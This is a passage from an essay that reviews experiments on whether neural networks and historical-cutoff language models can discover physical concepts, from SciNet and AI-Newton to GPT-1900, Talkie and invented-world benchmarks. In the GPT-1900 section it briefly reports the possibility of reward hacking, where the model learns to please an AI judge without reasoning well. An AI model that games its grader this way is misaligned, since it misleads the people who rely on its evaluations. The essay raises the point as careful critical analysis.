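The two histories mostly support Simon's view that discovery is ordinary problem solving. Planck took his counting method from Boltzmann, Einstein took his probabilities from the theory of gases, and Morgan took his geometry from Euler. Vine and Matthews combined seafloor spreading, magnetic reversals and the magnetism of cooling lava, three ideas that others had already proposed. Most of the steps could also be tested, for example against Rubens's measurements or Sykes's earthquake data, so nobody had to judge a whole new view of the world at once.

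A finished theory can hide how its makers got there. *Arches and Scaffolds*, a study of theory change in physics, compares new theories to arches built on scaffolds made from older ones. Once the scaffold is gone, the arch seems to have appeared all at once. The way people give credit also hides this gradual work. The physicist Arnold Sommerfeld named 14 December 1900 the birthday of quantum theory, and Darrigol thinks such stories last partly because they settle who deserves the honour.

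Still, the people who see a barrier are partly right. Between 1900 and 1911 physicists came to interpret Planck's equation in a new way, though the equation itself stayed the same. A program that scored formulas by their fit to cavity radiation would have given both interpretations the same score, just as scoring by fit would have rated Lorentz and Einstein equally on relativity. The reinterpretation mattered because physicists who treated quanta as only a counting aid would have had no reason to expect anything odd about the heat capacity of diamond or the electrons that light knocks out of metal.

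In both cases, the new meaning came from a comparison between fields. Einstein compared radiation with gases and then with solids, and Vine and Matthews compared the ocean floor with lava on land. A narrow system that worked only on cavity radiation, or only on magnetic surveys, would have lacked the other half of the comparison. Narrow systems could still have done much of the rest, including Planck's curve fitting and Le Pichon's calculation of plate motions, while people made the comparisons, as they did at the time.

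Quanta and plate tectonics are a poor sample of scientific discoveries, however. People cite them because they changed so much, so they can't be used to judge how often useful science needs such a change. Citing only successes also leaves out the new concepts that failed. Tharp's colleague Bruce Heezen proposed that the whole Earth was expanding, which was at least as bold as Hess's idea and explained the same valley in the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. In 1911 Planck proposed that resonators emit energy in jumps but absorb it smoothly, and physicists later abandoned that too. Both proposals came from leading experts who used the same data and much the same reasoning as the people who turned out to be right. A machine that invented concepts as freely as these scientists did would also produce many wrong ones, and it would need ocean surveys, seismographs or their equivalents to identify them.

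## Experiments in which networks learn physical concepts from data

Planck found his radiation formula partly because he looked at a quantity his colleagues ignored, while BACON could only work with the columns of numbers its programmers gave it. Since 2018, several groups have tested whether a learning system can find the useful quantities itself. They usually simulate an experiment whose physics is well understood, give the system the raw readings, and leave out the variables a textbook would use. Nearly all of these systems learn from only one kind of data.

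### Squeezing observations into a few numbers

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built a network called SciNet. They modelled it on a physicist who condenses a long series of readings into a few quantities and then answers questions using only those. It works like this:

1. An encoder takes in the observations, such as 50 positions of a swinging pendulum, and turns them into a few numbers, the latent variables.
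2. A decoder receives those numbers and a question, such as where the pendulum will be after seven seconds.
3. During training, a program compares the decoder's answer with the correct one and adjusts both parts to reduce the error.

The decoder never receives the observations, so everything it needs has to pass through the few numbers in the middle, which engineers call a bottleneck. Nobody tells the encoder what to put there. Training also discourages latent variables that carry unneeded information or overlap with one another, by minimising roughly

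error in the answer + β × information in the latent variables

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

The simulated pendulums differed in the strength of the force pulling them back to the middle and in the friction that slowed them. Of SciNet's three latent variables, one tracked the force, another tracked the friction, and the third hardly changed. In another test, a moving particle struck a second one attached to a rotating rod. This time SciNet had a single latent variable, which stored the total angular momentum, a quantity that is the same before and after the collision. In a third test, SciNet needed two latent variables to predict measurements on a qubit (the simplest quantum system) and six for a pair of qubits, the same numbers that quantum theory gives.

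### Mars as seen from the Earth

In SciNet's best-known test, Iten and colleagues assumed circular orbits and simulated the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth, once a week throughout Copernicus's lifetime. This gave 3,665 observations. SciNet received the two angles for one week and had to predict them for the following weeks. It had two latent variables, and the researchers allowed it to update them only by adding a fixed amount to each every week. SciNet learned the amounts during training.

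That rule did much of the work. These are the angles on circular orbits, counting from a week when the Earth passes directly between the Sun and Mars:

| Weeks later | Earth, from the Sun | Mars, from the Sun | Mars, from the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 4 | 27.6° | 14.7° | −7.5° |
| 8 | 55.2° | 29.3° | −5.6° |
| 12 | 82.8° | 44.0° | 3.9° |

Each planet's angle around the Sun grows by the same amount every week, but Mars temporarily moves backwards when seen from the Earth, so adding a fixed amount can't reproduce its position in the sky. SciNet's latent variables were mixtures of the Sun-centred angles of the Earth and Mars, and its predictions were typically within 0.4 per cent of a full circle. SciNet could not separate the two angles, because a mixture such as the Earth's angle plus twice that of Mars also grows by a fixed amount each week.

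Iten and colleagues overstate their result when they say that SciNet switched to a Sun-centred representation. The Sun's direction from the Earth already increased at a constant rate, because it is exactly opposite to the Earth's direction from the Sun, so SciNet needed only one new angle, the direction from the Sun to Mars. That angle also appears in Ptolemy's system. In a simplified version of the system, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre travels around a larger circle centred on the Earth. The direction from the Earth to the moving centre is the same as the direction from the Sun to Mars, and the direction from the moving centre to Mars is the same as the direction from the Earth to the Sun. SciNet's two variables make the motion simple, as Copernicus's did, but they fit an Earth-centred system just as well and so don't determine which body is at the centre.

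### Counting the variables in a video

SciNet's input was angles, so someone had already decided what to measure. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021) used video instead. State variables are the quantities that together determine what a system will do next. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, has four: two angles and the speeds at which they change. A version with an elastic arm has six, because the arm's length can change too.

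The method first trains a network to predict the next frames of the video through a fairly wide middle layer. A geometric calculation then estimates how many independent numbers are needed to describe the points in that layer. If the points lie along a curve, doubling the search radius around one of them takes in about twice as many neighbours. The increase is about fourfold if they lie on a surface, and about 16-fold if there are four state variables. Another network then compresses the layer to the estimated number of variables. The method found four variables for the rigid double pendulum and six for the elastic one, and could still predict later frames from them.

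*Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) later compared this method with a newer one, with less favourable results:

| System | True number | 2021 method | 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Elastic pendulum | 6 | 4.46 | 6.00 |

The older method's estimate for the elastic pendulum, rounded to a whole number, is two variables too low. Its variables also jumped while the pendulum moved smoothly. The newer method's variables changed smoothly, and one of them followed the angle of a single pendulum. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) reports the same problem, and also found that requiring smoothness made the variables more orderly. Counting the variables seems easier than obtaining ones that a person could use, and in both cases people had to specify what usable variables look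 like.

### Finding variables and equations together

With Mars, SciNet also depended on people for the rule by which its variables changed. Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, replaced the rule with a second network that learns how fast each latent variable changes. A standard numerical method then follows the variables forward, and a decoder turns them back into readings. The researchers repeated the training with different numbers of latent variables and kept the smallest number that worked well. They tried four cases from the history of physics:

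| Case | Simulated readings | Latent variables found | Mismatch in variables | Mismatch in rates of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus | Directions of the Sun and Mars from the Earth | Mixtures of the two Sun-centred angles | 3% | 10% |
| Newton | Distance between a light body and a heavy one | Mixtures of the distance and its rate of change | 1% | 3% |
| Schrödinger | Density of a quantum particle along a line | Mixtures of the wave function and its slope | 1% | 1% |
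| Pauli | Density of silver atoms in a uniform magnetic field | Mixtures of two wave functions and their slopes | 2% | 8% |

The mismatches show how far the network's results were from the nearest mixture of textbook quantities.

The Schrödinger case comes closest to inventing a concept, because no instrument reads out a wave function. In this simplified example, the readings give only its square, the density ρ = ψ². If *V* describes the forces on the particle, the two quantities obey

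ρ″ = ρ′²/(2ρ) + 2*V*ρ and ψ″ = *V*ψ

where one dash means the slope and two dashes mean the rate at which the slope changes. The equation for the density divides by ρ, so it breaks down wherever the density is zero. The equation for the wave function is shorter and has no such gap. That may be why training led to the unobserved quantity rather than the observed one.

Li and colleagues still had to decide which outside influences, such as *V*, to give the network. They could separate the mixtures in the Newton and Schrödinger cases only by assuming the general form of the equations in advance, and even that failed in the Pauli case. In that case, the network found that four variables were needed, although the readings showed only one stripe of atoms. In 1922 an uneven magnetic field had separated atoms into two stripes, which helped lead physicists to the idea of electron spin. Li and colleagues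 knew what the four variables ought to be because they had made their data with Pauli's equation. A physicist who knew only that four variables were needed would still have been far from the idea of spin.

### Programs that write their own definitions

Other programs look for explicit equations. AI Feynman, which recovered all 100 of its test equations, makes some new variables from the columns people give it. For example, it trains a neural network on the data, then uses the network to check whether the answer stays the same when two positions shift by equal amounts. If so, the program replaces the two positions with the distance between them. But it can only combine the columns it has, so it could not have introduced mass into a table that lacked it.

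AI-Newton, which Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Newton*, developed at Peking University, starts with less. Its data come from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, including random measurement errors. At first it has only the time, the positions of the balls, the lengths of the springs and the layout of each experiment. It then repeats a cycle up to 1,200 times:

1. It picks an experiment and a few of its existing concepts, partly with the help of a small neural network.
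2. It searches for combinations of them that stay constant or always equal zero.
3. It discards results that follow from simpler ones.
4. It stores promising combinations as new concepts and checks whether new laws also hold in other experiments.

Velocity is easy to define as the rate at which position changes, but defining mass takes an experiment. AI-Newton hangs different balls from the same spring and records how far each one stretches it. It stores this procedure as the definition of mass, so it can "weigh" a ball from any other experiment on the standard spring. BACON assigned numbers to wires in much the same way, but AI-Newton can reuse a ball's mass in collisions and orbits and use it to define momentum and energy.

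In some runs, AI-Newton defines mass by how fast a ball bounces on a spring, which gives the ball's inertial mass. How far the ball's weight stretches the spring gives its gravitational mass. AI-Newton finds that the two always agree, which is the fact Einstein set out to explain, and deletes one of them as redundant.

When a law fails in a new experiment, AI-Newton tries to repair it by adding a term. For example, total kinetic energy stays constant in collisions between balls, but not when a spring is involved. Adding a term that depends on the stretch of the spring makes the total constant again, and the program stores this term as a new concept, elastic potential energy. Similar terms for gravity lead to a general law of energy conservation. On average, the program found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and his law of gravitation, though its definitions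 of some quantities differed from the standard ones by a factor of two.

This is the best example so far of a narrow system that builds up a theory along with its concepts. But people had divided its world into balls, springs and slopes, chosen the experiments and fixed the forms that a law could take. Like BACON, it adds properties to things it already has but can't propose a new kind of thing. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that some ideas, such as the principles of quantum mechanics, are hard to write as formulas, and suggest adding natural language.

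### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network would arrive at Newton's mechanics just by learning to predict orbits. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values, and the network had to predict the next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousand times smaller than if it had guessed that each planet would stay where it was.

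Vafa and colleagues then tested the network on new tasks. Someone who understands mechanics should be able to take a few examples of an unfamiliar mechanical quantity and predict its value in other cases. The researchers made up 100 quantities that depended only on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the only things that matter in Newton's mechanics. They briefly trained a copy of the network on 100 examples of each quantity and recorded its predictions for other cases. If the network had organised what it learned in Newton's way, it would have made similar predictions for situations that Newton's mechanics treats as similar. Instead, it often made different predictions for those situations and similar predictions for very different ones.

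They also trained the network to predict the force on each planet, first with the true force at 1 per cent of the points along orbits in our own solar system. It predicted the rest poorly. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems, then used an equation finder called PySR to look for a formula connecting the predicted forces with the two masses and the distance. The correct formula is

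*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

PySR found a different formula in each of five samples, all of them wrong. Two of them were

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the answer from the most similar known cases. PySR recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

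The strange formulas probably don't describe anything the network had learned. Three of the five have the form cos(cos(…)) or cos(sin(…)), which always gives a number between 0.54 and 1. A force that followed them would vary by less than a factor of two, but distance alone changes the true force by a factor of nearly 20,000 between the closest and most distant orbits in the simulations. Most likely, the network had no law of force and PySR had fitted formulas to predictions with no clear pattern.

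The failure seems to be real, though the test may also look unfair because the force depends on the planets' masses, which the network could not have learned from their orbits. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit because it cancels out, as it does for falling bodies. But Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true forces from each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses do affect the motion, and the formula was still wrong.

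A second experiment, with the board game Othello, suggests why. Networks trained on lists of moves learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it made mistakes, but its wrong boards often allowed the same moves as the right ones. It had learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves. A network can likewise predict an orbit by continuing the curve, without a concept of force.

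Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on language models. They gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten values of the force in each of five solar systems, without saying they were forces. The models mostly predicted the remaining values badly. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence about today's general systems.

### Three changes that produced a force

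In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for what the orbit-predicting network lacked and tested three changes to its inductive bias.

The first concerned space. When a network treats 7,000 rounded coordinates as separate symbols, it starts with no information that 3,500 lies next to 3,501. It has to learn this from the data, and Vafa and colleagues' network had learned it only roughly. The best linear reading of a position from its symbols had an *R*² of 0.86, too inaccurate for working out distances. Using fewer symbols improved the network's map of space, and using the coordinates themselves removed the problem.

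But with plain coordinates, small errors built up from one prediction to the next until planets fell into the Sun or flew away. The second change added random noise to the positions during training, so the network learned to correct such errors. It then predicted orbits better than the version with symbols, whatever the amount of data.

The third change was to limit how much of the past the network received. Liu and colleagues measured how accurately they could read the force, or the shape of the orbit, from the network's internal representation:

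| Past positions available | *R*² for the force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler might have done. With two, it computed the force, as Newton would have. The reason is visible in an approximation that holds when the time Δ*t* between positions is short:

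next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

A network that has only the last two positions lacks nothing but the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

The network with 100 positions also made the more accurate predictions, so a developer who picked the better predictor would have kept the network that learned ellipses and discarded the one that learned forces. This is the clearest experimental support for the view, shared by Zahavy and Djajadikerta, that reducing prediction errors need not lead to a deeper theory. It also shows that a simple design change can overcome this problem. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's mechanics needs two, but someone without that knowledge could have tried different numbers of positions, or assumed that the present matters more than the distant past.

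They haven't fully answered Vafa and colleagues, however. Every simulation had a single planet and the same star, so the network never had to deal with different masses. They also looked for the force inside the network but did not test whether the network could use it in new tasks. Zhang reported in *Can AI Achieve an "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthrough?* (September 2026) that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, still thought that AI models could not infer general laws from sparse data. He wanted researchers to judge models on the simplicity and range of their theories as well as on accuracy.

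### Recognising a discovery without knowing the answer

One objection is that all the successes are rediscoveries. Iten and colleagues knew what SciNet's latent variables meant because they plotted them against the Sun-centred angles. An astronomer who had never thought of measuring angles from the Sun might have seen two meaningless numbers. Liu and colleagues admit that their method has the same weakness, since it can only find a quantity that someone thinks to look for. Knowing the answer may also have helped the researchers design the tests, for instance when they let SciNet's variables change only by fixed amounts.

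But failures are just as hard to recognise when the answer is unknown. Vafa and colleagues could tell that their network had the wrong law only because they knew the right one. Known physics is therefore a sensible place to start, and some of the checks would work on unknown physics too. Researchers can count the latent variables a task needs, or adjust one by hand and see how the predictions change. AI-Newton tests its laws against other experiments rather than against a textbook. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that people might recognise a discovery, even one they could not understand, by how much it simplifies the description of the data.

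These checks are weaker than comparison with a known answer, though. The 2021 video method also estimated 8 variables for a lava lamp and 24 for the flames of a fire, but nobody knows the true numbers. The same method later gave 4.46 for a pendulum that has six variables, so its figure for the flames could be well off. The experiments show that networks can find useful quantities that nobody gave them, but they don't yet show that people would recognise a useful quantity they had never seen before.

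### When a latent variable becomes a concept

A latent variable is a number that helps one network with one task, whereas scientists use a concept such as mass in many laws, measure it in several ways, and apply it to situations that nobody had in mind when it was introduced. SciNet's two angles would not help it predict the position of Venus, and they do not determine whether the Earth or the Sun is at the centre. Shalyt and colleagues cite the philosopher Mario Bunge, who argued that a theory that only connects inputs with outputs lacks "conceptual handles", meaning parts that someone could question or prove wrong.

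AI-Newton's concept of mass meets most of these requirements. It is explicitly defined, can be measured in more than one way, and appears in the program's laws of momentum, energy and gravitation. AlphaZero's chess concepts meet at least one, because another program could learn them and use them in new positions. So this objection applies to SciNet and the video methods, but not to every narrow system.

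Human concepts can also start with a very small role, as Planck's energy element did before Einstein applied it to light and to heat in solids. A latent variable could develop the same way if a system kept using it on new problems.

Iten and colleagues trained a separate SciNet network for each test, so nothing learned from the pendulum could affect how SciNet handled Mars. AI-Newton could reuse the concept of mass because all 46 experiments shared one store of concepts, but the experiments were all in mechanics. To do what Einstein did with the quantum, it would also have needed experiments on light and heat, and a language to describe them.

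## Language models that know nothing after a given date

SciNet and AI-Newton learned from measurements alone, but Planck and Einstein had also read other physicists' theories. A historical-cutoff model, a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date, starts with knowledge closer to theirs. If it proposed an idea first published after that date, it could not have copied the idea, unless its training data accidentally included later text.

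### General relativity from the books of 1911

Demis Hassabis described the best-known version of this test at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a system on knowledge up to about 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he proposed this as a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him saying today's systems "clearly would not be capable of doing that". He was still proposing the test later that year, when he had narrowed his forecast for AGI to two or three years, as reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

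Hassabis has also suggested ending a model's training data at 1901 and asking it to come up with special relativity. A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *Google DeepMind CEO Tests AI Creativity* (2026), predicts that a model would fail because it would identify the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's equations but try to resolve it without giving up absolute time. Most physicists at the time did the same, so the prediction is reasonable, but the commentary reports no experiment.

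The choice of year matters more than it seems to, because each year leaves a different step to find:

| Text up to | Already in print | Still to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Michelson and Morley's experiment, Lorentz's shrinking objects | Quanta, special and general relativity |
| 1901 | Planck's energy elements | Light quanta, special and general relativity |
| 1906 | Light quanta, special relativity | The equivalence principle, general relativity |
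| 1911 | The equivalence principle, space and time as a single spacetime | Curved spacetime, the final equations |
| 1913 | Einstein and Grossmann's ten equations for curved spacetime | The correct equations |

Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model's training data would already include the step that Zahavy thinks language models can't take if it covered everything printed up to 1911. The model would still have to find the curved geometry and the equations, but Zahavy thinks it could plausibly derive the equations from Einstein's assumptions. To test whether a model can take the earlier step, researchers would have to train it only on text from 1906 or before.

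### A protocol for the test

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld published a protocol for what they call the Einstein Test:

1. The developers give the testing team the system's design and training procedure.
2. An expert committee picks a historical breakthrough without telling the developers in advance. It assembles all the knowledge available before the breakthrough and removes everything later. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test, and the testers check that it has had no other outside knowledge.
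3. The testing team tells the system which problems scientists of the time were unable to solve.
4. A team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. If the system asks for the result of an experiment that was possible at the time, they provide it. If the experiment was not possible, they say so, and the system may design another, which the experts must arrange to have carried out.
5. The test ends when the system announces a solution, right or wrong, or gives up. The experts then compare its answer with the historical one. It passes if the answer is formally equivalent to the original or better.

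The fourth step addresses the weakness of a fixed table of data, which held back William Farr's work on cholera. A system taking this test could request data on who supplied water to each house.

The third step is the hardest to carry out fairly. The five researchers warn against a "guiding hand" that stresses facts whose importance became clear only later, but one of their examples has this fault. They suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Einstein's theory predicted time dilation, which physicists first measured in 1938, so it was not one of the puzzles that led to the theory. A system given this problem would already know that time is not the same for everyone.

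A machine could also pass the test without making the conceptual change it is meant to detect. One that derived Einstein's formula for the converted time *t*′ but kept the ether, as Lorentz did, would have produced mathematics formally equivalent to Einstein's. The examiners would also need to ask how the machine interpreted *t*′ and what consequences it predicted.

The protocol doesn't specify how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce, or how much time and computing it may use. If a system passed, the researchers would give it all of today's knowledge and ask for something new. Wolf's suggested test is close to this second stage, since it would use a recent discovery that the model hasn't read about.

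### Michael Hla's model of 1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, made a much smaller attempt in 2026. His model, Machina Mirabilis, also known as GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). He trained it on about 22 billion tokens (word pieces) of text from before 1900, then on extra physics texts, and then on examples of questions and answers. In the last stage, he gave it observations that contradict 19th-century physics, had a modern language model grade its explanations, and trained it to give more answers like the highly graded ones.

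The observations included the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the glow of hot objects. In some prompts, Hla also stated the assumptions of classical physics and asked which had failed. For gravity, he supplied Einstein's elevator thought experiment.

A few of the answers were striking. Given the photoelectric effect, the model suggested that light comes in "disconnected parts", which resembles Einstein's light quanta. Its account of gravity relied on something like the ether. But Zhang, summarising a report in *Nature*, says the model failed most of the time and usually imitated the wording of old physics books without connecting the phenomena. Hla had doubts about the good answers too. The model might have been parroting its sources, later knowledge might have leaked into its training text, or it might have learned to please the judge without reasoning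 well, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

The remark about light illustrates the first problem. Newton thought that light consisted of small particles, and physicists argued about this for much of the 18th and 19th centuries, so a library from before 1900 contains many statements that light comes in separate parts. The new idea in 1905 was the link between the energy of each part and the frequency of the light. If the model had worked out that link, it would have been hard to dismiss the result as a repetition of Newton's idea.

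The prompts also contained much of the answer. Listing the assumptions of classical physics and saying that one of them is false makes the task resemble a multiple-choice question. With eight assumptions on the list, a random guess would be right one time in eight. Making the list was part of the discovery, because few physicists in 1900 would have thought to include "two events that are simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for all". The elevator prompt contained even more of the answer, since it nearly stated the equivalence principle.

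A judge that knows modern physics can also steer a model towards the answer through its grades, without showing it any modern text. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes an intermediate version taken after 385 steps of this graded training. Even a yes-or-no grade can carry one bit of information, so 385 steps with at least one grade each could carry 385 bits or more. Ordinary English takes roughly one bit per letter, so "light comes in separate packets" needs about 30 bits. Training on grades is a very inefficient way to send a message, though, and nothing suggests that the judge spelled out an answer.

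According to the card, the model has to explain why 19th-century physics *fails* to account for the observations. This could teach a model to answer that classical physics is wrong whatever the observation, which would look like insight whenever the answer happened to be correct.

We can learn even less from the failures than from the successes. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested the basic version of Hla's model on school science questions, most with four possible answers. It got 23.9 per cent of the harder ones right, about the same as random guessing. A modern model of similar size, Qwen3-4B, got 51.6 per cent. The modern wording of the questions may have lowered the score of Hla's model, but it would be surprising if a system at this level had reinvented quantum theory. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, some 700 times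 as much text as Hla's model was trained on. Hla's model can also handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, and Einstein's first paper on relativity is several times longer.

### Talkie and the model from 1913

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They mention Hassabis's question and suggest testing whether such a model could arrive at later inventions like the helicopter or Alan Turing's theory of computation, but their first results measure simpler things.

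One is how surprising the model finds later history. They gave Talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature and calculated

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

In plain English text, each letter or space is one byte. If the surprise rises from 1.0 to 1.2, a description of 50 letters becomes about a thousand (2¹⁰) times less probable. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

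They also tested whether Talkie could write short programs in Python, a programming language that appeared 60 years after the model's cutoff. They gave the model a few examples and 100 attempts at each problem. It solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. Its best solution was a decoder for a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote it by changing a plus sign in the example to a minus, which suggests some grasp of reversing an operation. Performance improved slowly as the models got larger but remained far below that of models trained on the web.

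Luo and colleagues built a model called TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters and 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it and several others on historical events from Wikipedia, asking each model to explain an event and give its year. Correct answers about events after the cutoff are a sign of leakage. These are the results when the judge accepted any correct information beyond the wording of the question, even without the right year:

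| Model | Text up to | Earlier events it knew | Later events it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The low figures in the last column are weak evidence against leakage, because a model that forgets most of what it reads will also forget most of what leaks in from after its cutoff date. TypewriterLM recalled about a fifth of the events from before its cutoff date. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, its 0.6 per cent for later events would mean that about 3 per cent of them had left traces in its training text. Leakage will be a bigger problem for better models, which will remember more of it.

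### How later knowledge gets in

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date their holdings. A catalogue may list all volumes of a journal under the year of its first issue, even those published decades later. This is especially bad for a test about physics, since physicists publish in journals. *Nature* first appeared in 1869, so reports of the 1919 eclipse measurements that made Einstein famous could be labelled 1869.

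Old books can also contain new introductions and footnotes. An earlier version of Talkie could name the US president in 1936 and list the laws of the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Zhang reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

Even converting a page to text can let in facts from after the cutoff date. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from ordinary scanning software performed 30 per cent as well as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple corrections raised this to 70 per cent. Newer AI systems read old pages more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts that were not on the page.

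Teaching the model to answer questions can also expose it to later material. Levine and colleagues took sample answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude, Anthropic's language model, as a judge and as a partner for practice conversations. After this training, an earlier version of Talkie wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing each sample answer to use only words from the old passage it was based on, plus a short list of words such as "the". That keeps out the word "spacetime", but the model still learned from questions that Claude wrote and people checked.

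Strict filtering also leaves few scientific papers to train on. TypewriterLM's all come from the Royal Society and make up 70 million tokens, or 0.13 per cent of its training text. Almost all the rest came from Harvard's library and includes science books, novels and law reports. The text is in English, as is nearly all of Talkie's, while Planck, Einstein and many of the physicists they relied on wrote in German. These models would therefore lack some of the most important papers even if no later knowledge had leaked in.

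More text would help, but only up to a point. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be far weaker than those of 2026. Developers could strengthen a historical model by training it on logic puzzles and old mathematics, which need not reveal any later physics. Without such training, a strict version of Hassabis's test may only ever apply to models much weaker than the ones people want to know about.

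### Hiding the names from a modern model

Another approach uses a modern model and disguises the question. In *AInstein* (2025), Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate known discoveries as puzzles without their technical vocabulary and ask models to rebuild the solutions. One language model turns a paper's abstract into a statement of the problem, with instructions to be faithful to the original but leave out anything that hints at the solution. Other models then propose an answer, criticise it and revise it several times.

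This avoids the weakness of small historical models, but a modern model has probably read about the solution and may recognise it even without the familiar words. The problem statement also comes from a model that knew the answer, and in many discoveries stating the problem was a large part of the work. If someone in 1850 had asked Farr what living thing in the water could multiply in the gut, the answer would have been much easier to find.

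Relativity would be especially hard to disguise because a modern model might recognise it from the algebra alone, and removing the algebra too would leave very little physics.

### Worlds that nobody has written about

Leakage stops being a problem if the answer has never existed. Shalyt and colleagues recommended artificial worlds with hidden laws for this reason, and several groups built some in 2026. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) uses worlds with unusual laws of force, where a model must choose its own experiments. It scores predictions and explanations separately, and a language model grades the explanations against a list of points written by people. Scoring explanations would distinguish Lorentz's theory from Einstein's, which a test of formal equivalence can't do. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) responds to Hassabis's proposal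 in a similar way, with two judges for each answer and human checks on their verdicts.

*Unsatz* (November 2026) tested nine language models on 80 invented worlds from 20 subject areas. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven each solved between 17 and 24. Leaked answers cannot explain these successes.

When the models failed, they had often identified the hidden quantities in a world, or which parts affected which, but got the equations wrong. In a further test, four of the models retried 18 of the worlds with every hidden quantity recorded in the data, and still failed in 55 of 72 attempts. Having to invent hidden quantities was therefore not the only obstacle, and in many cases it can't have been the main one. The models also tended to choose between theories by how well they fitted old data instead of how well they predicted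 new data. This is a poor way to choose, because a theory can be made to fit old data by adding complications.

*Unsatz* also tested whether a discovery could be reused. Some models had a correct program for one world, either because they had found it or because the researchers had supplied it, and then tried a second world with the same underlying mechanism:

| | Second world shares the mechanism | Second world lacks it |
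|---|---|---|
| Model has a correct program | 15 of 42 solved | 2 of 42 solved |
| Model has none | 5 of 64 solved | 1 of 64 solved |

The program helped much more when the mechanism was the same, so the models were carrying over something specific to that mechanism. Mass is a concept, and not just a number that helps with one task, partly because it carries over in this way. The success rate was still only a little over a third.

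People design invented worlds using quantities and equations they already understand, so a model that solves one may have done so by trying familiar kinds of law from its training. Invented worlds can therefore show that a model discovers laws instead of remembering them, but not that it can go beyond the concepts people already have. The historical test does not have this weakness, because quanta were unfamiliar to everyone in 1900.

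### A test that could tell the difference

A better historical test would train several copies of the same model on text up to different years. If the copies with text up to 1899 and 1904 both fail to find special relativity and the copy with text up to 1906 succeeds, the obvious explanation is that the last copy read Einstein's 1905 paper. If the 1904 copy succeeds and the 1899 copy fails, something published in between probably helped, and historians could look for it. This would show how much of the idea was already in circulation before Einstein's paper. Luo and colleagues mention a family of models called Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, so such a series is possible on a small scale.

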